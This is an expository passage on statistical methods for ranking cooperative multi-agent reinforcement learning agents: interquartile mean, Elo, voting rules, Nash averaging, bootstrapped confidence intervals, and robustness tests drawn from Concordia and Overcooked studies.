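The interquartile mean ignores extreme scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends pooling an agent's scores from all training runs and tasks, discarding the lowest and highest quarters, and averaging the rest. A few outliers then have little influence, and the result varies less between experiments than the median does. Assuming that the extremes are unimportant is risky for cooperative agents, because an agent could fail completely with a quarter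 of its partners and all of those scores would be discarded.

### Turning points into wins

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess players. It gives each player $i$ a rating $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

After each match, player $i$'s rating changes by $K(S-\hat p_{ij})$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is usually 16 or 32. Elo is also a common way to rank language models (*Active Evaluation of General Agents*, 2026).

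To apply Elo to the table above, the evaluator treats each scenario as a match and the higher score as a win. A wins two-thirds of the matches, so its rating ends up about 120 points above B's. This method creates a win rate for games that don't have one, but it discards the size of a mutual gain. B's 30-point advantage in scenario 3 counts the same as A's 1-point advantage in scenario 1. A developer who picks A for its higher rating gets 28 fewer points over the three scenarios than with B.

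Computing Elo from direct matches between agents can be worse, because it would reward always-defect for exploiting its partners in the prisoner's dilemma. Comparing two agents' scores with the same third partner avoids this problem but still ignores the size of the difference.

Elo also assumes that skill fits on a single scale. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample from Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another version in 70% of games, the second version always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

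### Scenarios as voters

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treat each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents by score. For agents $x$ and $y$, the margin $M_{xy}$ is the number of scenarios in which $x$ scores higher, minus the number in which $y$ does. Three of the voting rules that they tested use these margins:

- Copeland gives an agent one point for every agent it beats by this count and half a point for every tie.
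- Ranked Pairs goes through the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each result unless it would complete a cycle with results already accepted.
- Maximal lotteries assigns each agent a probability, so that an agent drawn at random has an expected margin of at least zero against any alternative. In symbols, the probabilities $p$ satisfy $p^{\top}Mq\ge 0$ for every other set of probabilities $q$. An iterative version removes the agents with positive probability and repeats the calculation to produce a full ranking.

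Copeland, Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries all put an agent first if it beats every other agent. They differ when the results form a cycle. Suppose that, over nine scenarios, X beats Y in seven, Y beats Z in six, and Z beats X in five. Copeland gives each agent one point, so they tie. Ranked Pairs keeps the two results with the larger margins and ranks the agents X, Y, Z. Maximal lotteries gives X a probability of 1/3, Y 1/9 and Z 5/9, so Z comes first if the evaluator sorts by probability. Those probabilities are safer to read as a sign of a cycle than as a ranking.

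These voting rules compare scores only within a scenario, so they need no common scale. The drawback is that they weight every scenario equally, however much is at stake. With only two agents, all three rules choose the one that scores higher in more scenarios, which is A in the opening example.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested how well the rules predict results in seven-player Diplomacy. They ranked players using about 28,000 online games, then counted how many pairs of players each ranking put in the wrong order in 3,000 other games. Over 50 random splits of the data, Copeland made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo. The players averaged only about four games each, so there was little data on any one person. The test also measures only how well the rules predict who will finish ahead of whom, so it doesn't show whether they identify the players who create the most value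 for the group.

Arrow's theorem (1951) shows that no ranking rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examines when the choice of rule matters by checking whether models can be placed along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the models on each side of it lower the farther away they are. With an odd number of metrics and no ties, such an ordering makes majority cycles impossible. In tests of language models with three metrics, an ordering like this existed for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 settings. Evaluators of cooperative agents can check their own tables for cycles directly. If there are none, Copeland, Ranked Pairs and iterative maximal lotteries will agree, apart from ties.

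### Copies of scenarios and agents

A test set may contain near-duplicates, such as two partners that require the same response. The next table shows how adding a copy of scenario 1 or scenario 3 affects the opening example. The interquartile mean is calculated assuming four training runs with identical scores.

| Rule | Original | Scenario 1 copied | Scenario 3 copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | B, 16.7 to 7.3 | B, 15 to 8.3 | B, 20 to 5.5 |
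| Interquartile mean | B, 13.3 to 9.2 | A, 11 to 10 | B, 20 to 5.5 |
| Worst case | B, 10 to 0 | B, 10 to 0 | B, 10 to 0 |
| Elo | A by 120 | A by 191 | Tie |
| Copeland, Ranked Pairs, maximal lotteries | A | A | Tie |
| Nash averaging | Tie | Tie | Tie |

Copying scenario 1 reverses the ranking by interquartile mean, because scenario 3 now supplies exactly a quarter of the scores and all of them are discarded. Copying scenario 3 gives B a second vote, so A no longer has a majority. B still has the higher mean in both cases, but the size of its lead changes.

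Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that copies would make no difference. After rescaling each scenario's scores to run from 0 to 1, they set up a game between two imaginary players. One chooses agents to maximise the score, and the other chooses scenarios to minimise it. At equilibrium the second player has a set of scenario weights $q^*$, and each agent's rating is

$$\sum_k q^*_k\,x_{ik}.$$

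If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly. In the example, scenarios 1 and 2 each get a weight of 1/4 and scenario 3 gets 1/2, so both agents score 0.5. If a scenario is copied, the copy and the original split the original's weight.

For agents that compete directly, Balduzzi and colleagues use a similar game based on win probabilities. In one example, three agents form a cycle in which each beats the next about 99% of the time. Adding a copy of one agent makes another look best on average, but the Nash averages stay equal.

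Nash averaging assumes that an opponent chooses the test, so it can ignore most of the data. When Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents on 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight, and four agents tied for first. When they added a random player and human scores, four games again received weight, but only one was among the original four. With raw returns, if none are negative, a single partner with which every agent scores zero would receive all the weight, and all the agents would tie. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control of the weights away from users, who may have good reason to disagree with those weights.

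Copies of agents can also distort ratings. Lanctot and colleagues describe an agent that beats another 90% of the time. When they included ten copies of a third agent, Elo predicted that the first would beat the second only about 63% of the time. Ranked Pairs and maximal lotteries resist copied agents, but Copeland does not. None of the three resists copied scenarios, which Lanctot and colleagues defend because it lets evaluators give an important scenario more votes. Evaluators who use voting rules therefore need to remove accidental duplicates.

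### How the Concordia rankings differed

Scenarios in the Concordia contest had different randomised settings, so Smith and colleagues considered the raw scores incomparable, both between scenarios and between agents. They computed Elo ratings from pairwise wins and losses, presumably by checking which agent scored higher in the same scenario. Comparing wins and losses removes differences in scale, but an agent that draws an easier setting can still win by luck. Ranking the agents by their mean rescaled scores gave nearly the same order as Elo.

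The first stage ranked all 25 submissions and a baseline, and the final was between five submissions and the baseline. The table gives the finalists' ranks in both stages.

| Agent | Elo, full field | Maximal lotteries, full field | Copeland, full field | Elo, final | All three voting rules, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
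| megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 5 | 6 |

Smith and colleagues' report that the same three agents came out on top under every method holds for the final but not for the full field, where these rules agree only that megamind came first. An experimental method that treats every run as a separate vote put fluffyagent first and cgcal, the eventual winner, 13th.

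The agreement in the final is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each finalist beat every agent below it in the voting order, so there were no cycles and the three voting rules had to agree. Elo's agreement on the top three adds a little evidence, since Elo also depends on how often each agent won.

In the published Ranked Pairs result for the full field, megamind is tied with super_agent. This conflicts with megamind's Copeland score of 25, which means that it beat all 25 other agents, because Ranked Pairs always puts such an agent alone in first place. The two results must come from different comparisons, or one of them is mislabeled.

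In the full field, megamind led fluffyagent by 11 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 51.6% of comparisons. In the final, megamind came last by Elo. The two stages used different partners, so for this agent the choice of partners mattered more than the choice between Elo, Copeland and maximal lotteries.

### Resampling runs and partners

A ranking needs a margin of error that covers everything the evaluator wants to generalise over. Bootstrapping is a common way to estimate one. The evaluator draws a sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, and recalculates the scores. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of each agent's recalculated scores forms its 95% confidence interval. The evaluator can also re-rank the agents each time and report how often each comes first.

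To draw conclusions about a training method, the evaluator has to resample training runs, not only episodes. Agarwal and colleagues checked bootstrap confidence intervals from resampled runs against a large set of Atari runs. The intervals were reliable with ten runs but too narrow with three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends bootstrapping as the default, but notes that it usually needs more data than methods that assume a particular distribution.

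To draw conclusions about new partners, the evaluator also has to resample partners. Suppose every training run in the opening example gives identical scores. Resampling runs then shows no uncertainty. If the evaluator instead draws three scenarios with replacement, scenario 3 is missing from 8 of the 27 possible draws (30%), and A has the higher mean in all eight, so B's lead depends on that one scenario.

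*JaxAHT* reports bootstrap intervals stratified across teammates. Stratifying keeps every teammate in every resample, so the intervals describe performance with those teammates, not with new ones.

Agarwal and colleagues resample runs separately for each Atari game, which is reasonable when a new agent trains for each game. In a partner test, the same trained agent usually plays with every partner, so a run that produces a good agent tends to score well with all of them. The evaluator should therefore keep each run's scores together when resampling. If runs differed only in general skill, resampling them separately for each of 20 partners would make the margin of error about 4.5 times too small.

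Comparing many agents can produce false differences by chance. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, a 5% error rate per pair would produce about two false differences on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 45, which makes each confidence interval wider.

The spread across partners belongs beside the average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a performance profile, which plots the share of scores above each threshold $\tau$. With $m$ partners and $n$ runs,

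$$F(\tau)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[x_{kr}>\tau],$$

where $x_{kr}$ is the score of run $r$ with partner $k$, and the bracketed term is 1 if that score exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, B has more scores above 5, A has more above 10.5, and B has more above 20. The curves cross, which shows the reader that the order depends on what counts as a good score.

### Testing rare situations

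Some failures are too rare to affect any of these summaries. If an agent scores zero in a situation that arises in 1% of episodes, its mean falls by about 1%. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a remedy from software engineering, where programmers write small tests for unusual inputs. They placed Overcooked agents in hand-designed situations where the right action was clear, and recorded how often the agents succeeded in 50 attempts. The tests fall into three groups:

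- In tests of unusual states, the agent may start with the wrong object in its hands or find a finished soup on a counter.
- In tests of partner behaviour, a stubborn partner may insist on walking through the spot where the agent is standing.
- In tests that require memory, the partner stops moving or acts at random, and the agent has to notice this and take over its work.

No trained agent scored above 65%. A hand-written planning agent scored between 75% and 95% in the three groups, so higher scores were possible.

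The tests also gave different information from the average return. When Knott and colleagues started training episodes from positions in recorded human games, test scores generally rose, but the average return with held-out partners stayed the same or fell. Mixing two kinds of simulated people in training barely changed test scores but raised the average return, probably because the held-out partners were a mixture of the same two kinds. An evaluator who looked only at returns would have rejected the first change and adopted the second.

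Searching automatically for the partner that causes the worst failure is not a good substitute for hand-written tests. Knott and colleagues point out that such a partner could stand at the serving counter and block every delivery, which would reveal nothing about the agent. Hand-written tests avoid this problem, but they require situations with one clearly correct response, and an agent can pass them all and still fail in a situation nobody thought to include. Averaging the pass rate into the main score would hide the pass rate again, so evaluators should report it separately and list the tests each agent failed.
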